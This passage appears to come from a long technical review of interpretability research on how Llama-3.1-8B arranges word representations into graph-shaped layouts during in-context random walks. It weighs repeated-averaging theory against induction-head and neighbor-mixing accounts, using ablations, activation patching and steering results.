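| Residual connection, one tenth self and one tenth neighbor | 65% | 25% |

In the last row, the other 80% of the attention is uniform or goes to the sink. Such a model would still have much of its second pattern after 32 layers, the depth of Llama-3.1-8B. Feed-forward layers could also cancel the effect by favoring the second pattern over the first by just 5% per layer, compared with 38% in the first row. Yang and colleagues show that simple cases such as invertible linear maps limit this stretching, but their empirical check covers only attention.

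### Do real attention heads behave this way?

Yang and colleagues take the attention maps as given, whereas a transformer computes them at each layer from the vectors. They say they don't aim to explain why attention takes the assumed form. To check that it roughly does, they added up the attention in Llama-3.1-8B that went to the same word, to its neighbors or to the first position, and got just over 72%. They left out uniform attention because it covers every position, so including it would have brought the total to 100% wherever the attention went.

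The figure is less impressive than it looks, because on the 4×4 grid a head that spread its attention evenly over the whole walk would put 28% of it on the same word or a neighbor. Attention to the first position also counts toward the total but does nothing to arrange the words. The check records only which words receive attention, but the theorem also requires the attention weight to follow the words' frequencies, with little concentration on early positions.

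Previous-token heads fail the frequency condition. At "bird", such a head puts all its weight on whichever neighbor came just before, however long the context is. The next layer would then receive different vectors for different occurrences of "bird". The re-examination found this at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B. In the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk, vectors for the same word still formed separate clusters depending on the word before, rather than settling toward a single point.

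This is less of a problem for the theory's account of the plots, which show means. Each neighbor comes before a word about equally often, so a mean over many occurrences still contains an average of the neighbors. The averaging step could hold for the means even if the first theorem doesn't hold for the individual vectors.

Some of the layouts in Lepori and colleagues' results got worse again as the context grew. This is a different problem for the theory, because longer contexts should bring the vectors closer to their settled positions if attention keeps the assumed form. The heads may divide their attention differently at longer contexts, but the theory treats that division as fixed.

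### The crowded outer words

Yang and colleagues compared their predicted layout with the first two principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's representations on the 4×4 grid, using positions 2,360 to 2,560 of the context. They rotated the predicted grid slightly to line it up, which is legitimate because its two patterns are equally strong. The plots look alike, and the outer words crowd together in both. The comparison is only visual, so it doesn't show how much better the new prediction fits than the ordinary spectral embedding.

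Park and colleagues attributed the crowding to more frequent visits to the middle words. Yang and colleagues agree that visit frequency matters but say it acts through the averaging. Heads give more weight to frequent words, so the graph that shapes the vectors is the one with edge weights wₓᵧ, which are largest between middle words.

The table shows how much this changes the drawing. It lists edge lengths in three versions of the grid, relative to an edge between two middle words. The first version is the spectral embedding from the energy account. The second and third are the slowest patterns under repeated averaging, the second with all neighbors weighted equally and the third with the theory's weights.

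| Drawing | Corner to border | Border to border | Border to middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral embedding | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Averaging, neighbors weighted equally | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Averaging, neighbors weighted by visits | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Weighting by visits leaves the corner edges about as long as in the spectral embedding. It mainly shortens the edge in the middle of each side, which draws the corners in and rounds the outline. Equal weighting crowds the outer words considerably more. So repeated averaging predicts extra crowding, but the visit weights don't seem to cause it.

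Equal weighting may also be closer to what the heads do. On a random walk, each neighbor follows a word equally often, so an induction head would give the neighbors equal weight. The theory's neighbor attention, however, covers all occurrences of those neighbors, including ones reached from elsewhere on the grid. Measuring the edges in the model's plots would help decide between the two versions.

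### Why the energy falls but doesn't vanish

In the averaging account, the energy falls because the fast patterns, which have the most energy for their size, disappear first. The slow patterns remain and keep the total energy above zero.

The ring shows this if the layout is rescaled to the same size at every layer. When all the non-constant patterns start equally large, the energy falls from 2.22, on the scale used earlier, to 0.384 after ten layers. It can't fall below 0.382, the energy of a perfect circle.

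Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of check on Llama-3.1-8B, scaling the table of word vectors to a fixed size at each layer. The overall energy fell with depth, while the energy along the lowest-frequency patterns rose. The theory predicts this, but the rescaling contributes to the rise, because when the total size is fixed, some patterns must grow as others shrink.

Without rescaling, averaging alone would eventually draw all the words together. On the ring, even the pattern that shrinks most slowly falls to 37% of its original size after ten layers. Something else has to keep the words apart, and residual connections are an obvious candidate. Adding a residual connection to the half-and-half example makes that pattern nearly double in size at every layer. Some kind of growth clearly happens in the real model, where the plotted points spread out about thirtyfold between the first layers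 and the last.

The theorem also describes energy falling from layer to layer once the context is infinitely long. But Park and colleagues reported energy falling with context length at a fixed layer, reaching a minimum after fewer than about 26 words on the grid. The explanation for that would have to come from the within-layer half of the theory, which only sets an upper limit on how far the vectors are from settling.

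### The noise experiment

Yang and colleagues derived a new prediction from the theory. If fast patterns die out, a model should tolerate errors in its context that add only fast patterns. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by giving the walk a 1% chance at each step of jumping to a random word anywhere in the graph. On the 4×4 grid, about a fifth of such jumps would land on a neighbor anyway, which leaves about four illegal moves in every 500. They counted illegal moves over the last 500 words, both in the input and in the model's predictions. The input contained errors throughout, but the model predicted fewer illegal moves as the context grew, until its predictions were effectively always legal.

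A model would get the same result by copying the word that has most often followed the current one. After a middle word, each legal move occurs about 25% of the time and any particular illegal move about 0.06% of the time, so once a word has appeared several times, its most common successor is almost certain to be a neighbor. Copying would also produce more mistakes early on, when there are fewer examples, so the gradual improvement is not evidence against it.

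The number of illegal moves in the predictions depends on how the predictions are read. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes statistical induction heads, which reproduce the observed frequencies of all the moves from the current state. Sampling words from those frequencies would produce about as many illegal moves as the input contains, while taking only the most probable word would remove them.

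The result probably also has little to do with low frequencies. Random jumps spread evenly over all the words, so they add the same small amount of every word's vector to the average over the words that follow "apple". On the ring, this multiplies the neighbors' contribution by 0.99 for every non-constant pattern, fast or slow, so the order in which the patterns die out hardly changes. A model could tolerate this kind of noise simply because no single wrong move occurs often.

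The experiment measured only predictions, but the theory is about representations, so a more direct test would look at those. One could add noise that repeats a few particular illegal moves and check whether the layout changes as the averaging formula predicts. The model could still be both copying and averaging, because the same heads may do both.

### Does context erase meaning?

Yang and colleagues propose the theory to explain how context suppresses a word's original meaning. They treat that meaning as a mixture of patterns over the graph. As depth and context increase, the fast patterns fade, and the features they carried are, they write, "effectively erased". This fits the result for the ring of fruits and vegetables, where the new order replaced the pretrained layout in later layers.

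Even in the theory, any part of the original meaning that changes slowly over the new graph survives the averaging, so "erased" is too strong. For ten unrelated words on a ring, two of the nine non-constant patterns make up the circle, so on average they contain 2/9 of the original variation.

The weekday experiment is a harder case, since the calendar circle was still dominant at layer 21. On a new ring that again links days two apart, the calendar circle is a fast pattern. With half self and half neighbor attention, each layer would shrink it to 0.389 of its size, and the new circle to 0.812. To be twice as large as the new circle after 21 layers, the calendar circle would have to start out about ten million times as large, so the theory with these weights is clearly wrong about the weekdays.

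With a residual connection and only a tenth of the attention on each of self and neighbors, the factors are 1.078 and 1.162. The calendar circle would then need to start only about ten times as large as the new one to remain larger after 32 layers of this weak averaging. That is plausible, since the model learned the calendar order in pretraining and the days' original vectors don't need to contain much of the new order.

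Feed-forward layers could also rebuild the calendar circle at each layer, for example by recognizing "Monday" and adding back what the model knows about it. If this effect were strong enough, it would violate the theorem's condition on what happens between averaging steps, and adding layers would not help. Finally, about half of the steps in the weekday sequences were random, so the averaging would have been weaker than on a true walk.

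If the averaging is merely slow, the calendar circle's share should fall steadily through the later layers, whereas if other parts of the model restore the circle, its share should level off. Measuring the sizes of both circles at each layer, for several context lengths, would distinguish the two possibilities.

### Beyond random walks

The abstract listed for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, makes the same claims as the July version. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bias toward low frequencies occurs in all pretrained transformers that read data from Markov processes, in which the next item depends only on the current one. In an appendix, they extend the first theorem to other kinds of sequences, but only for heads that link each word to exactly one other and for combinations of such heads, and the result about layers still assumes a random walk.

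*In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) gives weights with which a transformer can calculate a graph's low-frequency patterns from its Laplacian. The calculation uses a power method, a standard technique that repeatedly multiplies vectors by a matrix until only the dominant patterns remain, as repeated averaging also does. The paper shows what a transformer built for this purpose could do, whereas Yang and colleagues claim that ordinary attention does something similar as a side effect.

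Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) report some evidence from other data in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of three-digit numbers that were constant, periodic or chaotic. They treated each token position as a node and used the model's attention weights as the edges. For simple sequences, the vectors varied smoothly over this graph. For chaotic ones, more of the variation was in the high-frequency half of the patterns, and the difference became clearer as the context grew to 500 tokens. Other models, including Microsoft's Phi-4, showed the same broad trends.

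So a model can keep a lot of high-frequency variation when the input requires it, which is a reason to doubt that low frequencies always dominate. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Bao and colleagues used a graph of positions that changes with the input and the layer, while Yang and colleagues used the fixed graph that generated the walk.

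## The challenge of early 2026: copying circuits and previous-token mixing

Repeated averaging needs many layers, each blending neighbors a little more. In early 2026, Andy Arditi proposed a simpler account in ICLR Blogposts, the ICLR conference's blog track. He argued that Llama-3.1-8B traces the grid by recalling which word followed which, and that the map-like layout is a byproduct of attention heads that this recall depends on. Park and colleagues had claimed that the model can predict well because its representations reorganize.

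Park and colleagues had argued against copying as an explanation. Their copying baselines did not match the model's accuracy curve, and they said copying would not explain why the representations reorganize. The second objection fails if the attention heads that make copying possible also arrange the representations to match the graph.

### Recall is enough on a walk

On a random walk, every successor an induction circuit can copy from the context is a legal move. Once "apple" has been directly followed by "bird" in one place and "house" in another, the circuit can split the probability between them.

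*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces a circuit that does this, whose output matches how often each successor has appeared. Induction heads in ordinary language models vary more. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) found that those in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, attend to competing successors in different ways depending on the context. This variation hardly affects rule-following accuracy, because a model gets full credit for recalling a single neighbor.

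Arditi tested only the grid, and the argument is weaker for Park and colleagues' ring of ten, where half of the steps are random. A model that copied all earlier successors equally would score only 60% on the ring, while one that copied only the most frequent successor would eventually score close to 100%.

### Removing the heads

To find the relevant heads, Arditi generated sequences of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens. An induction head at a repeated token should attend to the position just after that token's first appearance, 31 places back. Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 heads by their average attention to that position to find induction heads, and separately by their average attention to the previous token to find previous-token heads.

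Arditi then zeroed the outputs of the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads in a ranking while the model read 1,400-word walks on the 4×4 grid. The accuracy figures are averages over sixteen walks, one from each starting word. As a control, Arditi removed four random sets of 32 heads, none from the top 32 of either ranking.

| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the walk | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
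| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Thirty-two heads are 3% of the total, so the contrast with the random sets is strong evidence that the model relies on these particular heads. In jackransome's replication, removing the top 32 "copy heads" (apparently the previous-token heads) left accuracy at 28%, close to Arditi's figure.

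The change in accuracy over the length of the walk also fits an induction circuit. Accuracy is lower without the top induction heads but still rises as the context grows, whereas it levels off without the top previous-token heads. This is probably because the model has many induction heads, and the weaker ones can still make some use of additional examples. All of them rely on information about which word came before each position, and they lose much of it when the top previous-token heads are removed.

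The abstract in the ICLR Blogposts conference listing says that induction circuits can "fully" explain task performance, which is more than these results support. Even the largest ablations left accuracy above the chance level of about 20%. Lower-ranked heads of the same types or some other process may account for the remaining performance. The experiment shows that the top heads are necessary for good performance, but showing that they are sufficient would require a different test, such as disabling most of the other heads and checking whether the model can still trace the grid.

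The rankings are also based on where a head attends, which doesn't determine everything it does. Kapl and colleagues cite evidence that many heads that carry information about a whole task were induction heads earlier in training. Some of the heads Arditi removed could therefore contribute to graph tracing in ways other than copying.

The ablations don't settle whether the layout is a byproduct. Removing induction heads lowers accuracy but the grid remains, so a visible grid is not enough for good predictions. Removing previous-token heads damages both accuracy and the grid. This could happen whether these heads support accuracy and layout separately or support accuracy through the layout. Distinguishing these explanations would require destroying the layout while leaving the heads alone, then measuring accuracy.

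The layout comparison also uses only the first two principal components, so it would miss a grid that had moved to the third and fourth. A measure that uses all dimensions, such as distance correlation, would be more reliable.

### How one step of mixing makes a map

Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word, which on a walk is always a neighbor. A word's mean representation therefore contains roughly the word itself plus an average of its neighbors. Arditi calls this neighbor mixing, and tested it by giving each of the sixteen words a random vector eᵢ of 4,096 numbers and applying one step:

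ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σ eⱼ, with the sum over the words j in N(i)

Here N(i) is the set of neighbors of word i, and |N(i)| is their number. The first two principal components showed a shapeless cloud before this step and a clear 4×4 grid afterwards.

The ring of ten words shows why this works. Random vectors with this many dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other, so their variance is spread almost evenly over the nine non-constant patterns on the ring. The two patterns that arrange the words in a circle therefore start with about 2/9 of the variance, or 22%.

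As in the example of repeated averaging, mixing changes each pattern's size but not its shape. If a pattern goes around the ring m times, mixing multiplies its size by 1 + cos(36° × m) and its variance by the square of that factor.

| Times around the ring | Number of patterns | Factor | Share of variance before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ring) | 2 | 1.809 | 22% | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.309 | 22% | 31% |
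| 3 | 2 | 0.691 | 22% | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.191 | 22% | 1% |
| 5 (alternating) | 1 | 0 | 11% | 0% |

The squared factors of the nine patterns add up to 11, and the two ring patterns contribute 2 × 1.809² = 6.55 of that, or 60%. Apart from overall size, one layer of Yang and colleagues' averaging gives the same result when half of the attention is on the word itself and half is on its neighbors. One step is enough to put the ring in the first two components.

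On the 4×4 grid, the same calculation raises the share of the two slowest patterns from 13% to about 37%. It also produces the wide middle and crowded border that Park and colleagues saw. An edge at a corner is 0.45 times as long as an edge between two middle words, a stronger distortion than repeated averaging predicts. But the formula gives every neighbor the same weight, however often the walk visits it, so crowding in a plot is not evidence that visit frequency shapes the layout.

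When the experimenters sample pairs, half of the preceding words are random. Averaged over many occurrences, these random predecessors add the same vector to every word, and PCA removes it. The neighbors contribute half as much, so the factor becomes 1 + 0.5 cos(36° × m). The ring's share rises from 22% to 44%, while the next pair of patterns has 30%. Neighbor mixing therefore predicts a ring in this experiment too, though a less dominant one.

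One step of mixing also explains the weekday experiment better than many layers of strong averaging do. Suppose again that the new ring links days two apart. With sampled pairs, mixing multiplies the new circle by 1.31 and the calendar circle by 0.89. The calendar circle then stays in the first two components if it starts at least 1.5 times as large as the new one. That is easy to believe, since the model learned the calendar order in pretraining.

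### Single occurrences of a word

Vectors for the same word form separate clusters depending on the word before it, as expected if previous-token heads mix in the preceding word. Mixing should also place each cluster between the average positions of the two words. In Arditi's plot, which uses the plane found from the word averages, vectors for "math" just after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane", and those for "math" after "egg" between the averages for "math" and "egg". Other pairs of words behaved the same way.

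This is some of the best evidence for the mixing account, because it follows directly from mixing and the energy hypothesis gives no reason to expect it. The original plots could not have shown it because they contained only averages.

The clusters' positions could indicate how strong the mixing is. On the ring, adding two neighboring words' vectors with equal weight gives a point exactly halfway between the words' directions. If the preceding word has less weight, the point moves toward the current word. Arditi's plot shows the in-between positions, but the post doesn't use them to estimate the weight.

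### What a head actually copies

The formula adds the neighbor's vector unchanged. A real attention head can't do this because it first passes the vector through a low-rank transformation, whose output can vary in only a limited number of directions (128 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Arditi lists adding the vector unchanged among the main simplifications, along with omitting feed-forward layers and repeated mixing over many layers.

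The limit of 128 directions isn't a serious obstacle in itself, because sixteen words differ in only fifteen. What matters more is whether the transformed copy of a word still points partly in the same direction as the original. Suppose that a head adds a copy as long as the original vector, that the cosine between copy and original is the same for every word, and that the rest of the copy lies in unrelated directions. On a walk around the ring of ten, the shares of variance would be:

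| Cosine between copy and original | Ring (two components) | Alternating pattern (one component) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 8% |
| 1 (Arditi's formula) | 60% | 0% |

With a cosine of zero, the alternating pattern becomes the first component, ahead of the ring's two components, which account for only about 13% each. This happens because the alternating pattern differs as much between the neighbors of "apple" and those of "fig" as between the two words themselves. In Arditi's formula, the neighbors' values cancel the word's own. When the copy lies in unrelated directions, nothing cancels, and the pattern gets stronger.

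If the copy of the previous word exactly matched the original, induction heads would often copy the wrong word. With equal weights, the sum for "fig" after "apple" is identical to the sum for "apple" after "fig", so a head that should attend to positions after "apple" couldn't distinguish the two. Induction therefore requires the copy to differ from the original, even though the map depends on some resemblance between them.

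Both conditions can hold at once, because a cosine of just 0.1 is enough to put the ring ahead of the alternating pattern. But in that case the formula greatly overstates how strong a layout a single step would produce. The other layers would have to produce more of the layout, which brings the account closer to repeated averaging. Measuring the cosine for the top previous-token heads would show how much of the layout one step could explain.

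### Why the grid appears late

Previous-token heads work from the second word of the walk onward, so neighbor mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, as Arditi acknowledges.

Sampling can't account for the delay. Park and colleagues averaged over 50 positions in each of sixteen walks, so each of the 48 possible moves appears about 17 times in the sample, whether the positions come at the end of 200 words or of 1,400. If the vectors contained only a word and its predecessor, mixed in fixed proportions, the grid would be equally clear at both lengths.

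So something in the vectors must change as the context grows, and induction heads may cause that change. When a head at "apple" retrieves "bird" and "house" from earlier in the walk, it writes information about two neighbors into the residual stream at "apple". This is also neighbor mixing, and it should get stronger as the context provides more examples and the model relies on them more. The grid remained after the top 32 induction heads were removed, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Accuracy still rose without those heads, so other heads were presumably still retrieving neighbors.

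Removing the previous-token heads would disrupt both kinds of mixing, because the induction heads depend on them. This ablation therefore can't show that the layout comes from the previous word alone. Plotting the layout at several context lengths, with and without the induction heads, would help tell the two apart. If retrieval causes the late growth, the grid should stop getting clearer as the context grows once enough induction heads are removed.

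### Replies to the challenge

The most direct replies came from outside the original group. jackransome agreed that the copying heads account for most of the model's accuracy, and that neighbor mixing explains why the plane containing the grid changes when the same words swap places. But after an experiment that removed the plane, covered in the next section, jackransome rejected the claim that the layout is only a byproduct.

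In May 2026, Kowalyshyn and colleagues argued that the model uses both induction and a representation of the whole graph. They gave Llama-3.1-8B contexts that switched between a walk on a 4×4 grid and a walk on a ring of sixteen words, choosing the graph at random every 100 tokens. In one version, both graphs used the same sixteen words. When the two graphs were equally common, the plots at 1,400 tokens showed both layouts at once, in perpendicular directions. The researchers argued that an induction circuit would instead produce a single blend.

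But neighbor mixing doesn't predict that. Suppose mixing adds to each word's representation half the average of its grid neighbors and half the average of its ring neighbors. If the two arrangements are unrelated, this multiplies the slowest ring patterns by about 1.43, the slowest grid patterns by about 1.36 and a typical pattern by 0.93, so both layouts stand out. PCA puts them in perpendicular directions because its components are always perpendicular and patterns from two unrelated arrangements overlap little. The result is therefore compatible with a single blended average.

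Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that accuracy on the grid took longer to rise as the ring's share of the context increased. They interpret this as competition between two hypotheses about which graph produced the text. But a model that only copied would also be slower. If the ring took up half of the context, the text would have to be about twice as long to contain the same number of grid moves.

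They argue that the grid takes longer because it is more complex, and support this by fitting a model in which more complex graphs need more evidence. They measure complexity as the number of bits needed to list a graph's edges, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted penalty for complexity is positive, whereas they expect induction heads to give a value near zero. But with only two graphs, anything that makes the grid slower to learn would make the penalty positive, including the ring's higher rate of return to the previous word. A better test would use several graphs with different numbers of edges but similar rates of return. Their interventions on the language model's vectors are stronger evidence, because they change its predictions directly.

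Arditi limits the conclusion to walks where remembering pairs of words is enough. He cites Lepori and colleagues' finding that models make little use of these layouts in other tasks, but also 2025 work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in the context changed how a model used a word's meaning. He suggests studying tasks with hierarchical structure, where simple induction may fail. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, noting that induction heads are known mainly for predicting repeated patterns.

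Hosseini and colleagues withheld certain pairs of words, and the model still favored them. This is the clearest case in the graph experiments of the model going beyond simple recall. Repeating Arditi's ablations in this experiment would show whether the same heads are responsible when the model has no earlier example of the pair to copy.

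## Tests of whether the layout drives the predictions

A layout can be easy to read out of a model and still have no effect on what the model predicts. Several groups have tested for an effect in word graphs by changing the vectors while the model is running and checking how the predictions change. Their results show that later layers use the directions in which the layout lies. But each experiment also changed something else that affects the prediction, either the information that identifies the current word or the moves that the model had already copied from the context.

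### Moving a word to another place

Park and colleagues tried to move the current word to a different place on the graph. Suppose the walk has just reached "apple" and the target is "opera". They changed the vector for "apple" so that its first two principal components matched the average for "opera" over the last 200 positions, and left the rest of the vector alone. If a word's position in the plot determines the prediction, the model should now predict a neighbor of "opera". They used 1,000 contexts and moved the last word of each to every other place on the graph. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbor of the target:

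| Change to the vector | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Three components moved | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The scores without the intervention are above zero because different words can share a neighbor. "Bird" is a legal move from "apple", but it is also next to "opera", so predicting it counts as a success even if the intervention did nothing. On the grid, a model that always moved legally from its real position would score about 0.14.

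The effect is large. On the ring and the grid, at least one of the top three predictions was a neighbor of the target in more than 90% of cases. (For the honeycomb, the published top-three rate of 0.32 and total probability of 0.69 seem to have traded places. If none of a word's neighbors is in the top three, its neighbors, of which there are at most three, can't have more than half of the probability between them. A top-three rate of 0.32 would therefore limit the average probability to 0.66.)

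Park and colleagues concluded only that the components have some causal role, and called their method rudimentary. One reason for caution is that the same components also help to distinguish the words. The first two account for about 60% of the variance among the word averages on the ring and 37% on the grid, according to the neighbor-mixing formula from the previous section. Moving "apple" to the position of "opera" therefore also makes its vector more like the vector for "opera" in general. An induction head in a later layer might then copy the word that followed "opera" earlier in the walk, without using a map.

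Moving the third component as well raised the success rate by 11 to 16 percentage points, even though that component isn't a coordinate of the flat drawing and, on an ideal ring, belongs to a pattern that repeats twice around it. The increase supports the reading that success depends on how closely the whole vector resembles the target's, although the third component could also carry finer information about the graph.

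Replacing a word's entire vector can redirect a model. When David and Fomin replaced one weekday's vector with another's, Gemma-31B followed the substituted day every time, compared with 14% expected by chance. A random vector of the same length had no effect beyond chance. Park and colleagues' intervention may work as a partial swap.

### Removing the map

In March 2026, jackransome tried to remove the layout entirely. This required finding directions that contained the layout in more than one walk. The plane of the grid changes when the same words change places, and jackransome found that it also changes when the words are different.

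jackransome used the same arrangement of the same words throughout. Ten runs each supplied two directions, and a second PCA on all twenty found three directions that accounted for 93.3% of their variation. jackransome then removed these three directions from the model's vectors while the model read ten new 1,500-word walks over the same arrangement.

| What jackransome removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
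| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| Three layout directions | 69.5% |
| Top 32 copy heads | 28% |
| Top 32 copy heads and the layout directions | 20% |

Removing the three layout directions lowered the model's accuracy by 19.9 percentage points, which is 28% of its accuracy above the chance level of 18.8%. The model could still do most of the task without them. jackransome suggests that other directions may hold similar representations, or that the layout may have more than three dimensions.

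The random control is weak. Three random directions contain on average about 0.07% of the variation among the word vectors, whereas jackransome chose the layout directions because the word averages vary so much along them. The control therefore shows only that removing three arbitrary directions is harmless. A fairer comparison would remove an equal amount of variation from directions that separate the words but don't show the grid. If that also caused a 20-point drop, the drop would come from making the words harder to tell apart.

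jackransome also combined this removal with the removal of attention heads. With only the top two copy heads removed, the two losses roughly added up. jackransome inferred that these two heads aren't the only source of the layout, and that they also help the model in some other way. On this view, the layout is a significant part of how the copy heads produce good predictions, though not the whole of it.

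The result of removing the layout directions along with all 32 heads is harder to interpret. With the heads already removed, removing the directions lowered accuracy by another 8 points, almost to chance. But Arditi had found that removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupts the grid. If jackransome removed much the same heads, little of the grid was left in those three directions, yet removing them still lowered accuracy. They probably contained something else that mattered, and the identity of the words is the obvious candidate.

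### A formula for changing beliefs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed grid and ring walks in one context to test whether Llama-3.1-8B infers which graph produced the text or only copies moves. They first described the model's accuracy with a formula adapted from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

That paper studies personas, such as a narcissistic or psychopathic one. The researchers gave the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations to push it toward the persona. They treat the examples as evidence and the steering as a change in the model's initial belief:

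log-odds of the persona = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + am

In this formula, b is the initial leaning, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant γ sets how much the examples count, and the constant a sets how much the steering counts. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less than the one before. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's answers at r = 0.98.

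The "dual" in the title refers to the examples and the steering. Kowalyshyn and colleagues say the paper gives evidence that Bayesian updating and induction circuits both contribute to in-context learning, but its main experiments don't test induction circuits.

For graph tracing, Kowalyshyn and colleagues dropped the steering term and added a starting accuracy p₀ and a final accuracy q:

accuracy = p₀ + (q − p₀) σ(b + γN¹⁻ᵅ)

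N is now the number of words of context, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose accuracy starts at 20% and ends at 95%, with b = −4, γ = 0.283 and α = 0.5. After 50 words, the log-odds are −4 + 0.283 × √50 = −2, which gives a belief of 12% and an accuracy of 29%. At 200 words, the log-odds reach zero and accuracy is halfway between 20% and 95%. It reaches 86% at 450 words.

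A good fit wouldn't show that the model holds beliefs, since imperfect copying also produces a smooth rise. In mixed contexts, Kowalyshyn and colleagues replace N with the number of words that come from the graph in question. Their formula therefore predicts that the model will learn the grid more slowly when the context has less grid text, and copying predicts the same.

### The complexity penalty

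Their argument for structure inference depends more on b, which includes the complexity penalty mentioned in the previous section. The penalty is λ for each bit needed to list a graph's edges:

b(grid) = b₀ − 96λ

b(ring) = b₀ − 64λ

These two equations have two unknowns, so they can fit any two values of b exactly, with λ = [b(ring) − b(grid)] / 32. The positive λ that Kowalyshyn and colleagues found means only that the fitted b was lower for the grid than for the ring.

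The curves constrain b only weakly. In the example above, changing b from −4 to −15 hardly changes the curve if γ becomes 7.40 and α becomes 0.867. Accuracy is then 26% instead of 29% after 50 words, still halfway through its rise at 200 words, and 84% instead of 86% after 450 words. Taken literally, however, the new b lowers the starting odds from 1 in 55 to about 1 in 3 million.

This problem seems to have affected the real fit. When the two graphs shared their words, the fitting procedure pushed b₀ to −15, the lowest value it allowed. Kowalyshyn and colleagues say this may have biased λ toward zero. Reaching the limit also suggests that b is a poor measure of how skeptical the model was at the start.

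They also compared their formula, which has eight adjustable numbers, with a five-number version in which the model learns both graphs at the same rate. The eight-number version fit much better, even after a penalty for the extra numbers. So the model learns the two graphs at different rates, but this could be because a walk on a ring returns to the previous word more often.

The measurements of the representations add little evidence that the layout drives the predictions. Neighbor mixing also predicts the two perpendicular layouts in mixed contexts. For the ring alone, Kowalyshyn and colleagues predicted that the geometry would increasingly mirror the graph, and they write that the geometry and the improvement in accuracy "move together". Yet their energy measure, where lower is better, rose from 0.785 to 0.828.

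### Replacing the final vector

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' interventions provide more direct evidence. The first, activation patching, copies a vector from one run of a model into another. They generated 200 pairs of 1,400-word walks over the same words, one on the grid and one on the ring. Both walks in a pair ended at the same word. They ran the model on the ring walk and, after a chosen layer, replaced the vector at the final position with the one from the grid walk.

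They scored the result by subtracting the average logit of the current word's ring neighbors from the average logit of its grid neighbors. They rescaled this difference so that 0 means the usual preference after a ring walk and 1 means the usual preference after a grid walk. They also calculated an unscaled score for "held-out" grid neighbors, which never appeared next to the current word in the ring walk.

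| Replaced after layer | Effect on preference | Held-out neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.00 |

Both walks end at the same word, so this method can't work by changing which word the model is at. This is an advantage over moving "apple" to the position of "opera". However, the method also transfers everything else in the final vector, including any neighbors the model has already copied from the grid walk.

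The near-perfect figure at layer 30 is unsurprising, because only one layer remains and the vector already contains most of the prediction. Replacing the vector after the last layer would give exactly 1, however the model arrived at the prediction.

The held-out neighbors do not rule out copying, although Kowalyshyn and colleagues hoped they would. The ring walk contained no moves between these neighbors, but the grid walk crossed each edge about 58 times in 1,400 words, counting both directions. The transferred vector could contain what the model copied from those examples. A stricter test would leave the same edges out of both walks, much as Hosseini and colleagues withheld certain pairs of words.

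The order of events across layers also fits copying. After layer 16, the later layers can still attend to the ring walk and retrieve moves from it, which would explain why held-out grid neighbors still lagged. By layer 30, the model has little opportunity left to do this. If the vector at layer 16 contained a usable map of the grid, one might expect these neighbors to do better. Kowalyshyn and colleagues accept that the delay suggests local evidence about moves remains important.

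### Steering toward the grid

The second intervention tested whether one direction could turn a ring preference into a grid preference. Kowalyshyn and colleagues took the average final vector of 1,000 grid walks and subtracted the average final vector of 1,000 ring walks. They then added multiples of this difference to the model's final vector in 500 new ring contexts, at layers 20 to 28.

Adding five times the difference had an average effect of 0.449 on the same scale. Subtracting five times the difference had an effect of −0.192, which shifted the predictions toward the ring. A random vector of the same length gave 0.019, and a vector calculated after shuffling the grid and ring labels gave −0.006. These controls show that the direction is related to which graph the model was given.

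But adding the difference once should be enough to move the average ring vector to the average grid vector, and that had an effect of only 0.087. At that size, the direction therefore accounts for little of the preference. The larger effect required adding five times the difference.

Steering could also have an effect of 0.449 without making the model favor the grid. If the grid and ring preferences are about equally strong, a score of 0.5 means no preference between them, so steering could reach 0.449 just by weakening the ring preference. For example, the vector might make the model less confident in the moves it had copied, since a word has three neighbors on average on the grid and only two on the ring. Held-out grid neighbors were much harder to promote by steering, which fits this possibility.

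Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that induction circuits and a representation of the whole graph operate together, noting that neither full inference nor pure copying describes their results well. The two processes could coexist. Removing attention heads gives strong evidence for copying, but the evidence here for a separate representation of the graph is also compatible with copied moves and neighbor mixing.

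### Further interventions

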